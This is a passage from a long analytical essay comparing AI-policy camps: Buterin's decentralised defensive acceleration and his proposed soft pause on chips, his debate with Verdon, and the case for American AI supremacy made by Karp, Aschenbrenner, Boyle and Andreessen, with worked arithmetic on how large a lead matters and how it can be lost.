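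He wrote the essay days after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to reinstate him. Buterin thought the episode showed how badly a small, unaccountable board could handle such power, even with good intentions. He complained that too many plans involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", a phrase Unchained quotes. His complaint covers AI safety advocates as well as accelerationists. Unchained goes further and describes the two camps as branches of one Silicon Valley ideology that ends in authoritarianism. That description is hard to reconcile with the founders' dislike of central control.

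Yet Buterin doubts that many competing AIs would stay in balance. Ethereum runs on thousands of computers, whose owners choose among several programs that do the same job. One of these, Prysm, once ran on more than 70% of the network, so a single bug in it could have done great harm. Its share fell below 45% after community members campaigned for others to switch. Buterin stresses that the market did not achieve this on its own. If a community devoted to decentralisation needed a campaign to balance the use of free software, AI developers with billions of dollars at stake are very unlikely to stay in balance without a deliberate effort.

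In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about global problems, Buterin gave a further reason, which depends on how AI capability grows. If one developer is a year behind another and capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable. But if better AI speeds up AI research, so that capability grows at a percentage rate proportional to its current level, capability follows the curve 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is the time at which the curve reaches infinity. If T is year 10 for the leader and year 11 for the follower, the leader is 1.1 times as capable at the start, twice as capable at year 9, and 11 times as capable about five weeks before year 10.

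The follower has stayed exactly one year behind. No real quantity reaches infinity, and the follower may catch up when the leader runs short of chips or electricity, but by then the leader may have used its advantage to make that impossible. An e/acc supporter would rely on leaks, copying and open-weight models, which all shorten the lag. But near the end of this curve, even a one-month lag becomes a large gap.

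Buterin applied the same distrust to countries. He saw the good that American weapons were doing in Ukraine in 2023, but he asked whether supporting e/acc meant becoming an "America maximalist". He argued that enthusiasm for military technology assumes that the strongest technological power will be on the right side in most conflicts, now and in future. He also feared what any government could do at home with AI surveillance. He headed his section on the subject "The sky is near, the emperor is everywhere", reversing a Chinese saying about the distance between villagers and their ruler, which AI surveillance removes.

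This objection is central to the split among accelerationists. A supporter of American dominance can reply that a world led by China would be worse, and Buterin does not deny it. He objects to relying entirely on the character of one government, whose leaders change every few years while its weapons and surveillance systems remain. In 2024 he similarly warned cryptocurrency supporters against backing politicians merely for calling themselves "pro-crypto".

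### Liability and a soft pause

By January 2025, Buterin thought there might not be much time to build defences. In his second essay, he considered a scenario in which AI would match humans within about three years and far exceed them a few years later, and he proposed two policies for that case.

The milder option is legal liability for harm that AI causes. Buterin would consider making users, deployers and developers liable, but he prefers to keep liability close to the user, who decides what the AI does. That would favour tools that follow a person's intentions over systems that act by themselves, and give companies less reason to close their models or spy on their customers. The drawback is that an anonymous user with no money cannot pay for a catastrophe.

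If Buterin became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would choose a "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware. Governments would be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. In one version, every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it keep running only if it received a weekly signature from each of three international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running. Consumer computers would be exempt.

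A decentralist has reasons both to support and to oppose this design. It limits the abuse of power quite cleverly, because no signatory could use the system to favour a friend and an army could not easily obtain an exemption. But each of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI computing by refusing to sign, and the threat of refusal would give it influence over everyone. A quarrel among the three could disrupt a hospital that depended on AI.

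Cheating is a bigger problem. If a government hid chips amounting to 5% of the world's computing power, and the pause cut the rest from 95% of the original total to 5%, that government would hold half of the computing power still running. Because a deep pause makes a secret stockpile more valuable, it would require thorough inspections by people with the authority to carry them out. Buterin's emergency measure would also be easiest to run while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, a concentration that decentralists normally want to end.

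He says neither policy is a permanent solution, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do today. A temporary, universal limit is compatible with decentralisation if it actually ends and the defences are ready by then. It still concentrates less power than export controls, which let one country decide who may have the chips.

### The debate of March 2026

Buterin and Verdon debated on 25 March 2026, on a podcast run by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's venture capital firm. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) presents the main question as whether people can steer acceleration at all. After an introduction, the speakers spent about twenty minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation before turning to their core disagreement.

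Buterin was less confident that humanity can steer technology than his theory requires. Coinlive reports that he thought it safer for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, to arrive in eight years than in four, but questioned whether humanity can choose the slower path. He would accept a delay of four years but not of four hundred. He also complained that acceleration in America is very uneven, with people building advanced technology in cities where others sleep on the streets, and that more computing power will not speed up the work of attending to individual lives.

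A rough calculation shows why the length of the delay matters. About 60 million people die each year. On the generous assumption that general AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, a four-year delay would mean 240 million preventable deaths, about 3% of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be justified if it cut the chance of extinction by more than three percentage points. Since the researchers estimate that chance at 5 to 10%, the extra four years would have to remove 30 to 60% of the danger. At the same rate, a delay of four hundred years would mean 24 billion deaths, more than any reduction in extinction risk could prevent among people now alive.

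Verdon expects delay to make things worse. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, an article on the exchange that quotes neither man, attributes to him the view that broad competition spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. If careful developers slow down to build safeguards, less scrupulous ones may pull ahead. This fits what he wrote in 2022, when he worried most about control from above. Verdon sees concentrated control as the threat, but Buterin also fears the loss of all human control, so he has to weigh the two dangers against each other.

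Buterin and Verdon agree most on practical matters. They spent about eighteen minutes of the debate on open source, open hardware and local intelligence, meaning AI that runs on a person's own device, where no company can read the conversation or cut off access. Verdon also has a business interest in this, since his company, Extropic, is trying to build chips that run AI on far less energy. If it succeeds, more people could afford substantial computing power. Buterin also wants cryptographic tools, such as proofs that let outsiders audit a company's model without seeing its parameters.

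The programme gave less attention to states and armies. a16z crypto's list of topics includes surveillance and concentrated power, but not military AI or rivalry between countries. The list therefore omits the part of Buterin's 2023 essay that most directly challenges the national-dominance strand. Verdon was the wrong opponent for that argument anyway, because his theory gives no reason to prefer one state to another.

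Neither man's programme has an answer to the concentration of hardware. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* points out that blockchains handle software and coordination, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips costing hundreds of millions of dollars. It adds, against Buterin, that online communities may need weeks to vote on a proposal while AI keeps changing, and that AI companies could buy votes where voting power depends on how many tokens a person owns. The history of the internet is a problem for Verdon's side, because the internet spread information widely for a time before a handful of platforms centralised it again.

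### Can anyone tell a shield from a sword?

Buterin's programme depends on recognising defensive technology in advance. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the danger of an arms race depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Missile defence can be hard to classify, because a country with a good enough shield can strike first and survive the retaliation. Its neighbours may therefore reasonably see the shield as part of an attack. Similarly, biologists who study dangerous viruses to design vaccines also learn what makes the viruses dangerous.

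One way to sort these technologies is to ask what happens when everybody has them. If every building has clean air, everyone is safer, and a poisoner gains nothing from having a filter too. Resilient power supplies also make everyone safer, and Buterin singles out such infrastructure partly because it has little offensive use. The result is less certain for a program that finds software flaws, which helps defenders if they can repair the flaws faster than attackers exploit them, but otherwise helps attackers.

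General-purpose AI is the hardest case because the same model can do all of these things. D/acc offers clear guidance on air filters but much less on whether to publish the weights of a more capable model, which is the question that divides accelerationists. Giving defenders a head start would help, but whoever decides who counts as a defender would hold much of the central power that Buterin wants to avoid.

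### Can a careful builder keep up?

Even if Buterin's supporters identify the right technologies, they still have to pay for them, and he says himself that the market will not choose them for profit. A company that spends a fifth of its budget on public defences has less left for its own models than a rival that spends nothing on them. Customers may reward some kinds of safety, such as secure software, but nobody earns much by preventing an epidemic. Buterin's second essay therefore discusses how to fund public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid. Donations can support air-filter research, but they are unlikely to match what the largest AI companies spend on computing.

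Therefore, d/acc works best when added to a race that is already fairly even. If one developer is about to pull far ahead, defences built slowly by volunteers may arrive too late. The blogger Scott Alexander has discussed a different response, known as Plan C, in which a supposedly safe company tries to gain a decisive lead. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), safety-minded laboratories would press for a worldwide halt once they were ahead of less trusted developers.

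Buterin rejected Plan C in an essay published around the start of December 2026. He argued that a closed race would breed mistrust even among laboratories that care about safety, since each would have to trust the winner to give up its advantage. He proposed broader access to open-weight models, wider defences, and splitting a model's weights so that no single holder has all of them. The same weights can't be both split and published, so these proposals would have to apply to different models. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also lists cryptographic checks and international oversight among his proposals.

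By then Buterin had moved closer to supporting a direct slowdown of AI. Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* in November that he backed slowing the race to build data centres. A slowdown in one country would be open to Verdon's objection that the less careful pull ahead, so Buterin needs limits that bind everyone. In his 2025 essay he contrasted this approach with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to win a decisive lead first and then make China accept limits. Buterin thought that plan combined the dangers of a race with those of a monopoly. His own plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to restrain themselves while each still has a chance of winning.

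## The case for American supremacy, 2023–2026

Buterin does not want the future to depend on the character of one government. Writers who want American supremacy reply that somebody will control the most powerful AI, and that if it isn't the United States, it will probably be China. Their case developed over four years and has no founding document like the e/acc notes. It appears in an essay by the venture capitalist Katherine Boyle (2022), a newspaper article by Alex Karp of Palantir (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the book *The Technological Republic* by Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska (2025), and a manifesto that Palantir posted on X in April 2026.

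Together these texts make an argument in four steps:

1. AI will decide which countries have military and economic power.
2. America's rivals will build it whatever America does.
3. An authoritarian lead would be worse than an American one, and it might last.
4. Industry and the state must therefore join forces to keep the United States ahead.

Boyle contributes only to the last step, because she does not discuss AI itself. Karp states the other three steps briefly and writes mostly about what engineers owe their country. Aschenbrenner tries to establish all four.

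### AI as the source of military power

Karp (2023) argued in *Our Oppenheimer Moment* that democracies need more than moral appeal to prevail, and that "hard power in this century will be built on software". He drew on the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that the power to hurt an opponent is bargaining power. A country can benefit from weapons it never uses, provided its rivals believe it would use them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* Palantir's more recent claim that the atomic age is ending and that the next era of deterrence will be based on AI.

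Schelling's theory makes that claim harder to defend. It holds that a threat works only if the opponent anticipates violence, so a weapon the opponent does not know about will not deter it. Satellites can count missile silos, but a foreign government cannot easily tell what a secret AI model can do.

Aschenbrenner makes a bolder prediction in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI systems much smarter than the smartest humans) could be as decisive as the 20 to 30 year technological advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

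He expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He also thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. If two countries started with economies of equal size, and one grew at 30% a year while the other grew at 3%, the first economy would be about ten times as large as the second after ten years.

Advocates of American supremacy do not all want the same degree of superiority. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour a race seldom use the term. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", and Karp writes of an advantage that will constrain America's adversaries.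 A country can deter attack while roughly level with its rival, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades. Karp's argument from deterrence therefore shows mainly that America should not fall behind, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument requires the United States to be far enough ahead to dictate terms.

### Why they expect no restraint from China

Karp concedes that fears about AI are "not unjustified", but he opposes a pause, writing that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology. Palantir repeated the phrase three years later in its manifesto, whose text Galactik Views reproduces.

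Karp can point to a case within one country where a company's refusal did not stop the work. In 2018 Google, after protests from its staff, declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a military AI programme, and Palantir took over the work. The example is less informative about countries, because governments watch one another and may speed up or slow down in response. A Chinese official could also read Karp's article, swap the names of the two countries and reach the same conclusion. If both sides reason this way, each will behave as the other expected.

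Karp has given different accounts of how much his view depends on what rivals do. Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, quotes him as favouring "very heavy" legal constraints on military AI if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build it. But in a statement to the Senate, he said the United States should seize its first-mover advantage regardless of how its adversaries behave, because AI would make its armed forces more effective. A treaty that inspectors could verify would remove much of the reason for a military race under the first account, but under the second America should press ahead even if China signed.

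In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China's models were at best comparable with those of second-tier American laboratories, but he saw a clear path for China to catch up by building more data centres and stealing American methods. He admitted that he did not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and that its government might prove incompetent, but he considered it too risky to count on that.

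He fears an authoritarian lead because AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a rebellion. A ruler with millions of obedient robots would not need them, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach quotes him telling an interviewer that the race would settle whether liberal democracy survives.

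Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and that people should trust in experiment, competition and the correction of errors. He does not base his case for American supremacy on Americans having better values. Verdon and bayeslord defend variance on much the same grounds. But Aschenbrenner wants one country to dominate the others so that many ways of life can survive, which makes sense only if that country keeps tolerating them.

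Palantir's manifesto is less pluralist, describing some cultures as "middling, and worse, regressive and harmful". DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that critics saw the manifesto as evidence of "techno-fascism". Aschenbrenner's argument is better because it is about institutions and would also count against the United States if American institutions stopped correcting their mistakes.

### Start-ups, contractors or a government project

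Boyle, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, argues in *Building American Dynamism* (2022) that American government is failing and that the technology industry is the only part of the economy to have kept its energy over the previous 25 years. She concludes that start-ups should take on national problems, from defence and public safety to housing and education. Her examples include the rocket company SpaceX and Ryan Petersen, the founder of a freight company, who took a boat out to study the backlog at the Port of Long Beach in 2021 and tweeted his remedies.

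She blames regulatory capture and special interests for the state's decline, as decentralists do, and she wants many companies to compete. She also compares the roughly $1 trillion that investors put into American start-ups over two decades with the $6 trillion spent on the War on Terror. The comparison is a poor guide to who should run defence, because armies, unlike investors, often cannot choose which problems to take on.

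a16z (2026) recalls that saying "America" out loud stunned Silicon Valley in 2022, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine soon afterwards changed everything. By March 2025, according to Ulevitch and Boyle (2025), in *From Thesis to Meme to Fund*, her thesis had become a dedicated fund of $600 million.

Karp cares less about how many companies there are than about whom they serve. He complains that engineers who happily improve ad placement will not write software for the Marines, although their fortunes depend on their country's protection. In *The Technological Republic*, Karp and Zamiska call for a new Manhattan Project run jointly by government and the technology industry. Palantir's manifesto says engineers owe their country a "moral debt" and suggests moving away from an all-volunteer army so that everyone shares the risk of war.

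Karp believes private companies should serve the state partly so that they can remain private. He has warned that an industry will be nationalised if it takes people's jobs and is also seen to defy the military (Fortune, 2026).

Aschenbrenner thinks something close to nationalisation is coming anyway. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls it insane to expect the government to let a start-up develop superintelligence, and compares this to letting Uber improvise an atomic bomb. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort. They might remain contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are, but the government would be in charge and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, because Congress did not know about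 the Manhattan Project. Private companies could develop civilian uses freely once the dangerous early period had passed.

His plan rules out publishing the best models. He argues that if they were released openly, China would get the same systems, build more data centres to run them and take less care, so the result would not be "a thousand flowers blooming in the US". Terrorists and rogue states would get them too. He also expects rising costs to leave only two or three leading developers, regardless of people's views on open source. He would allow the release of models a couple of years behind the frontier, which would spread the benefits more widely without giving up the lead.

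Aschenbrenner dismisses the effective accelerationists by name in *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter. He agrees that progress must continue, but calls them dilettantes who deny AI's dangers only by denying how powerful it will become. This is unfair to Verdon, who expects intelligence to spread to the stars. The dispute with Boyle is more interesting, because she also wants America to win. But she favors many competing companies over his single project, so they differ greatly on who should hold power inside the country.

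### What an eight-month lead is worth

Suppose that AI capability doubles every four months and that the best American laboratory is eight months ahead of its Chinese rival. The American system is then two doublings ahead, or four times as capable. In general, if capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader's system 2^(L/D) times as capable.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
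|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 8 months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 256 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 64 times | about 17 million times |

Aschenbrenner expects the situation that worried Buterin, in which AI speeds up AI research and a fixed lag becomes a growing gap. He calls this an intelligence explosion, and it is why he thinks a lead of only months could decide the contest. In the table, it would move the two countries from the left-hand column towards the right.

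A fourfold lead in capability does not make an army four times as strong. The Gulf War coalition won with tanks, aircraft and guided bombs that factories had already delivered and crews had learned to use. Suppose the American system designs a drone today, the Chinese system can design the same drone eight months later, and factories in both countries need 24 months to produce it in large numbers. The United States then has the drone in month 24 and China has it in month 32, which gives the United States an eight-month lead. If Chinese factories need only 16 months, both countries have the drone in month 24 and the United States has no lead. Aschenbrenner would answer that a cyberattack needs no factory, and he suggests that superhuman hacking alone might disable an older military.

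Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. An attacker that destroyed or intercepted 98% of a country's 200 warheads would still be hit by four. To be decisive, a lead therefore has to provide nearly perfect protection. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could provide it by locating the quietest submarines, sending tiny drones to sabotage missiles and mass-producing interceptors. He may be right, but his forecast depends on several technologies that do not yet exist, and all the important ones would have to work the first time.

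Finally, the leader has to use its advantage before the rival catches up. Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. In that time it did not stop the Soviet bomb programme or push Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe. It had few bombs at first and was unwilling to start another war.

### How a lead disappears

If China steals the file that holds a model's weights, the advantage in the example immediately falls from four to one, whatever the model cost to train. Aschenbrenner's *Lock down the labs* singles out the theft of a model that can do AI research, since a thief could use it to start its own intelligence explosion.

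In the short run, he worries even more about algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a laboratory get more out of each chip. He estimates that American export controls roughly triple the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories, and that the secrets could be equivalent to having ten to a hundred times as much computing power. If both countries spend the same amount, cheaper chips and a tenfold gain from better methods give the United States thirty times as much effective computing power. If the methods leak, that advantage drops to threefold, and China can cancel it by tripling its spending.

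Some people doubt that stolen methods would help much, because running a huge training project takes unwritten skills. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese engineers already have those skills and that a one-hour call could convey the missing recipe. RAND, an American research organisation, finds algorithmic insights far harder to contain than model weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. This supports his fear of theft but makes his remedy look less reliable, since it relies on the government closely vetting and monitoring the people who know the key details of a breakthrough. He believes that only dozens of people at each laboratory need to know them.

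Under the strict security he proposes, data centres would have no outside connections and be guarded like military bases, researchers would work in secure rooms, and running any code would require approval from several people. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) likewise concludes that protecting model weights from foreign states would take unprecedented security.

These precautions would slow research, but Aschenbrenner makes a good case that the slowdown is bearable. If security slowed the American laboratory by 10%, it would lose a tenth of a month of its lead every month, so an eight-month lead would last 80 months, while a single successful theft could end it in a day. But a company that adopted the precautions alone would lose ground to its American competitors, so he wants the government to impose them on every American company in the race.

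Lawful copying also reduces a lead. A laboratory that knows what worked elsewhere can skip the experiments that failed, and it can study finished systems released as open-weight models. Aschenbrenner notes that a well-known Chinese model used essentially the same architecture as Meta's openly released Llama 2. If copying cuts the Chinese lag from eight months to two, the American advantage falls from a factor of 4 to about 1.4.

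Chips are another weak point. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out that AI chips are largely made and packaged in Taiwan, and that moving the supply chain to America would take years. It also warns that tampered parts could let Chinese spies into data centres that a national project had built to keep them out. A blockade of Taiwan would be worse. If it halted American progress for eight months while China continued with chips made at home, America would lose the lead in the example without any theft.

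Aschenbrenner did not expect chips to hold China back for long. In 2024 he estimated that Chinese AI chips cost two to three times as much as American ones for the same performance, which he thought China could afford. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

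Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, shared that concern in the summer of 2026. In an interview reprinted in *Palantir CTO says the power grid is a bigger AI threat* (2026), he named the power supply and public hostility to data centres as the immediate obstacles. He said that AI prosperity in America faced a threat of "suicide, not homicide". This is awkward for advocates of supremacy, because many of those opposing data centres are American voters who do not want one nearby.

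### Whether a race leaves time for safety

Critics object that laboratories in a race will skip precautions. Aschenbrenner takes this seriously, but argues that it is a reason for the United States to seek a larger lead. With a lead of only two months, he writes, the country would have no margin for safety and would rush towards systems it could not control. If the lead were two years, it could use some of that time to make sure its systems were safe, for example by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion.

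The table shows how much such a pause would reduce the American advantage. If the doubling time stays at four months, a six-month pause cuts a lead of 24 months to 18 and the advantage from 64 times to about 23, which is still very large. It cuts a lead of eight months to two, and the advantage from 4 times to 1.4. The United States cannot use the same months for both safety and dominance, so Aschenbrenner's answer works only if the lead is long to begin with. American officials would also have to know how long it was. If their spies could tell them only that China was between two and fourteen months behind, a six-month pause might look reckless.

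The laboratories must also agree to stop together, because a company two years ahead of China but one month ahead of an American competitor has almost no time to spare. Aschenbrenner cites this as a reason to merge the laboratories. It also counts against Boyle's vision of many start-ups, at least for the most dangerous systems, and leaves supporters of American dominance with an unwelcome choice between competition at home and a margin for safety.

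Karp wants guardrails that limit how freely AI programs can connect to power grids, military networks and air traffic control, but he rejects a halt. In September 2026, according to IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026), he acknowledged that AI would bring costs and disruption but argued that falling behind might be the greater danger.

Whether he is right depends on how bad the two outcomes would be as well as how likely they are. Suppose racing raises the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 10% and lowers the chance of lasting authoritarian dominance from 30% to 10%. Racing is then worthwhile if authoritarian dominance would be at least a quarter as bad as the catastrophe, because the first risk rises by 5 percentage points and the second falls by 20. People who think a dictatorship would eventually fall will consider it less bad, relative to a catastrophe,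 than Aschenbrenner does. If racing only leaves the two countries level, it reduces the risk of authoritarian dominance by much less, and the case for racing is weaker.

### How rivals would respond

A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to act while it still has one. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this, warning of strong incentives to strike first and of attempts to sabotage data centres. He thinks the contest could end during a world war.

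He would reduce the danger by offering China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. America would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would give up its own project and accept safety rules. But this offer would come after the most dangerous period, in which China watches the United States pull ahead. The Chinese government, which already distrusts Washington, would also have to trust a promise from a country that could disarm it at any time.

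Aschenbrenner argues that the deal would be unstable if made earlier, between close rivals. The arms treaties of the 1980s were stable, in his view, because each side kept thousands of warheads and a few hidden ones would have made little difference. An AI treaty between close rivals would be more like a promise to own no nuclear weapons at all, since a secret project might gain a decisive advantage within months. This is a strong objection to any agreement without intrusive inspections, including the slowdown that Buterin wants.

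His historical precedent is weaker. He calls American leadership on nuclear weapons "the only path that's been shown to work", but the Non-Proliferation Treaty is better evidence for cooperation between rivals than for supremacy. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together in the 1960s, when both had large arsenals.

*Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and disputes his claim that he is only predicting a race. It argues that telling officials national survival depends on winning makes them more likely to start one, and makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The essay draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to humanity because they treated them as matters of national defence. Aschenbrenner insists his main claim is descriptive, but he also tells American laboratories they have a duty to work with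 the military, so the objection is fair. However, the objection doesn't show that China would hold back if American writers used gentler language.

A related criticism is that supremacy may not last. William Hartung, in The Nation (2025), reads Karp's book as support for a new global arms race. In the Common Dreams version of the essay, he recalls that predictions of permanent American nuclear superiority proved to be wishful thinking. Aschenbrenner can answer that no earlier weapon improved itself, but that answer again depends on a very fast intelligence explosion. Without one, China could catch up as the Soviet Union did.

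### Who would control the project at home

The writers who defend supremacy also have money at stake. Karp's company sells software for choosing targets and planning missions, as he acknowledges in his 2023 article. Boyle's firm invests in defence start-ups, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) notes that Aschenbrenner invests in AI. Military demand can concentrate power even without bad motives. A start-up whose main customer is the Pentagon survives only if officials keep buying, so the government can decide which of these companies grow.

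During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Karp told Mathews that the armed forces should have "wide license" to use AI against foreign enemies, but that technology companies should form a consortium to set limits on its use inside the United States. Such limits bind only the companies that accept them, and Palantir's own work shows how much domestic use they would still allow. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Palantir won a $30 million contract in 2025, without competitive bidding, for an AI platform that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations.

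Aschenbrenner considers private control the greater danger. He argues that the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries. He adds that the army could already seize power, and that nobody would try to prevent this by giving nuclear weapons to lots of private companies.

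But his own account of dictatorship undermines part of this defence. Robots programmed for perfect obedience, which he says would free a Chinese leader from the risk of a coup, would also free an American president from generals who refuse illegal orders. Courts and elections would remain, but they ultimately depend on armed people being willing to respect them. Aschenbrenner concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how the project's checks and balances should function.

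He does suggest one check from outside the country, an alliance of democracies that would develop superintelligence together. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which the United States and Britain pooled their nuclear research and promised not to use the bomb against third parties without each other's consent. Three years later Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets.

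## One coalition up to the 2024 election

Verdon's vision of many competing AI developers is incompatible with Aschenbrenner's vision of a single government project, but no accelerationist had to choose between them before the 2024 election. The practical question was whether Washington and California would regulate AI, and both camps opposed regulation. Marc Andreessen had already argued for both open competition and American supremacy, and he and Ben Horowitz, the co-founder of his firm a16z, turned those arguments into a political programme.

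### Free competition at home, victory abroad

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, rejects four common fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepts a fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but thinks criminal law and AI-based defences can deal with it. He then adds a sixth danger, Chinese global dominance in AI, and ranks it above the rest. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control people and intends to export it through 5G networks, foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. His answer is Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War, "We win, they lose."

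Three of his closing proposals are about competition. Big AI companies should build as fast as they can but get no protection from rivals, start-ups should face no obstacles and receive no government help, and open-source AI should spread without regulatory barriers. But he also wants the government to work with companies on defences against crime and disease, and to help them bring American and Western AI to "absolute global dominance", including inside China. A government could perhaps promote American AI in general without favouring particular companies, but that becomes harder once it is buying weapons.

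Andreessen's case against banning AI raises a bigger difficulty. He says that AI is only mathematics and code, that it will be everywhere like air, and that stopping it would take a world government watching every computer. If so, the United States cannot keep it from China either. His position is consistent only if dominance means that people everywhere use American AI, not that China has none of its own. This reading fits his argument about inequality, which is that the owner of a technology earns the most by selling it to the largest possible market, all 8 billion people. A company would therefore want Chinese customers, even though a general preparing for war with China would not want it to have the product. The military lead that Aschenbrenner advocated a year later was a different goal.

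Andreessen's October 2023 manifesto has the same gap. Just before the passage on American strength, he calls technology "universalist" and says it is built by talent from all over the world. He doesn't explain why something universal should strengthen one alliance more than its rivals.

Few readers minded the passage on American strength. The political scientist Daniel Drezner quoted it that same week in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*. He found it true but not new, and joked that a version of it had probably appeared in every essay on America's future in *Foreign Affairs* for a century. The passage was general enough for almost any American to accept, which made it useful to a coalition.

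Andreessen also knew that talking about China helped his case in Washington. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023) reports his account of two conversations he could have there with the same person. In one, the government hated technology companies and wanted to damage them, but in the other, about China, it needed them to succeed. His fear of China may be sincere, but a decentralist who wanted fewer rules also had a practical reason to talk about it.

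His colleague Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, took the case to a Senate forum on doomsday risks, where he said that alarm without data could lead to misguided regulation and stifle innovation (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). At one of the firm's American Dynamism summits, he and the Republican senator Todd Young discussed open innovation and American leadership as a single cause. a16z introduced their conversation as a case for supporting AI research "from the classroom to the war room".

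### Does openness help America win?

Open competition and American victory are compatible if openness makes America win. Andreessen defended this idea in January 2024, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why open-source AI mattered for national security. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), he recalls that software companies used to hide their code to keep attackers from finding its flaws. The flaws remained, and anyone who obtained the code, for instance by getting a cleaner to plug in a USB stick at night, could find them all. He argues that publishing code forces programmers to make it secure even against people who can read it, and lets many others look for mistakes.

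This argument works well for ordinary software but less well for AI models. Nobody can read a model's weights as they would read code, so outsiders can test a model but cannot fix it line by line. In late 2023, Andreessen, Horowitz and others wrote to President Biden that recent advances had resolved this opacity, a claim Casado later admitted was false. Open code also protects users against intruders, but it does not protect anyone against the person running the program, which is the danger that matters when a foreign army downloads a model.

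Andreessen also argued that secrecy doesn't work. In March 2024 he quarrelled on X with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) took a headline from Khosla's side of the dispute: "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Andreessen replied that American laboratories had the security of Swiss cheese, so if the comparison held, the government must nationalise OpenAI at once. According to *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024), he did not want this and was mocking people he called "AI authoritarians". Three months later Aschenbrenner published much the same reasoning as a serious argument.

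If Chinese spies can steal everything, secrecy shuts out American start-ups without holding China back. But weak security is also a reason to strengthen it, and a stolen model usually arrives later than a published one. If capability doubles every four months, an eight-month lead makes the American system four times as capable as the Chinese one. If publishing cut the lead to two months, openness would have to make American progress four times as fast, doubling capability every month, to keep that advantage. If it shortened the doubling time only to three months, the American system would be about 1.6 times as capable.

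China would also move faster, helped by American work. Anyone who mainly wants new medicines should welcome this, but it is a poor way to build a military lead.

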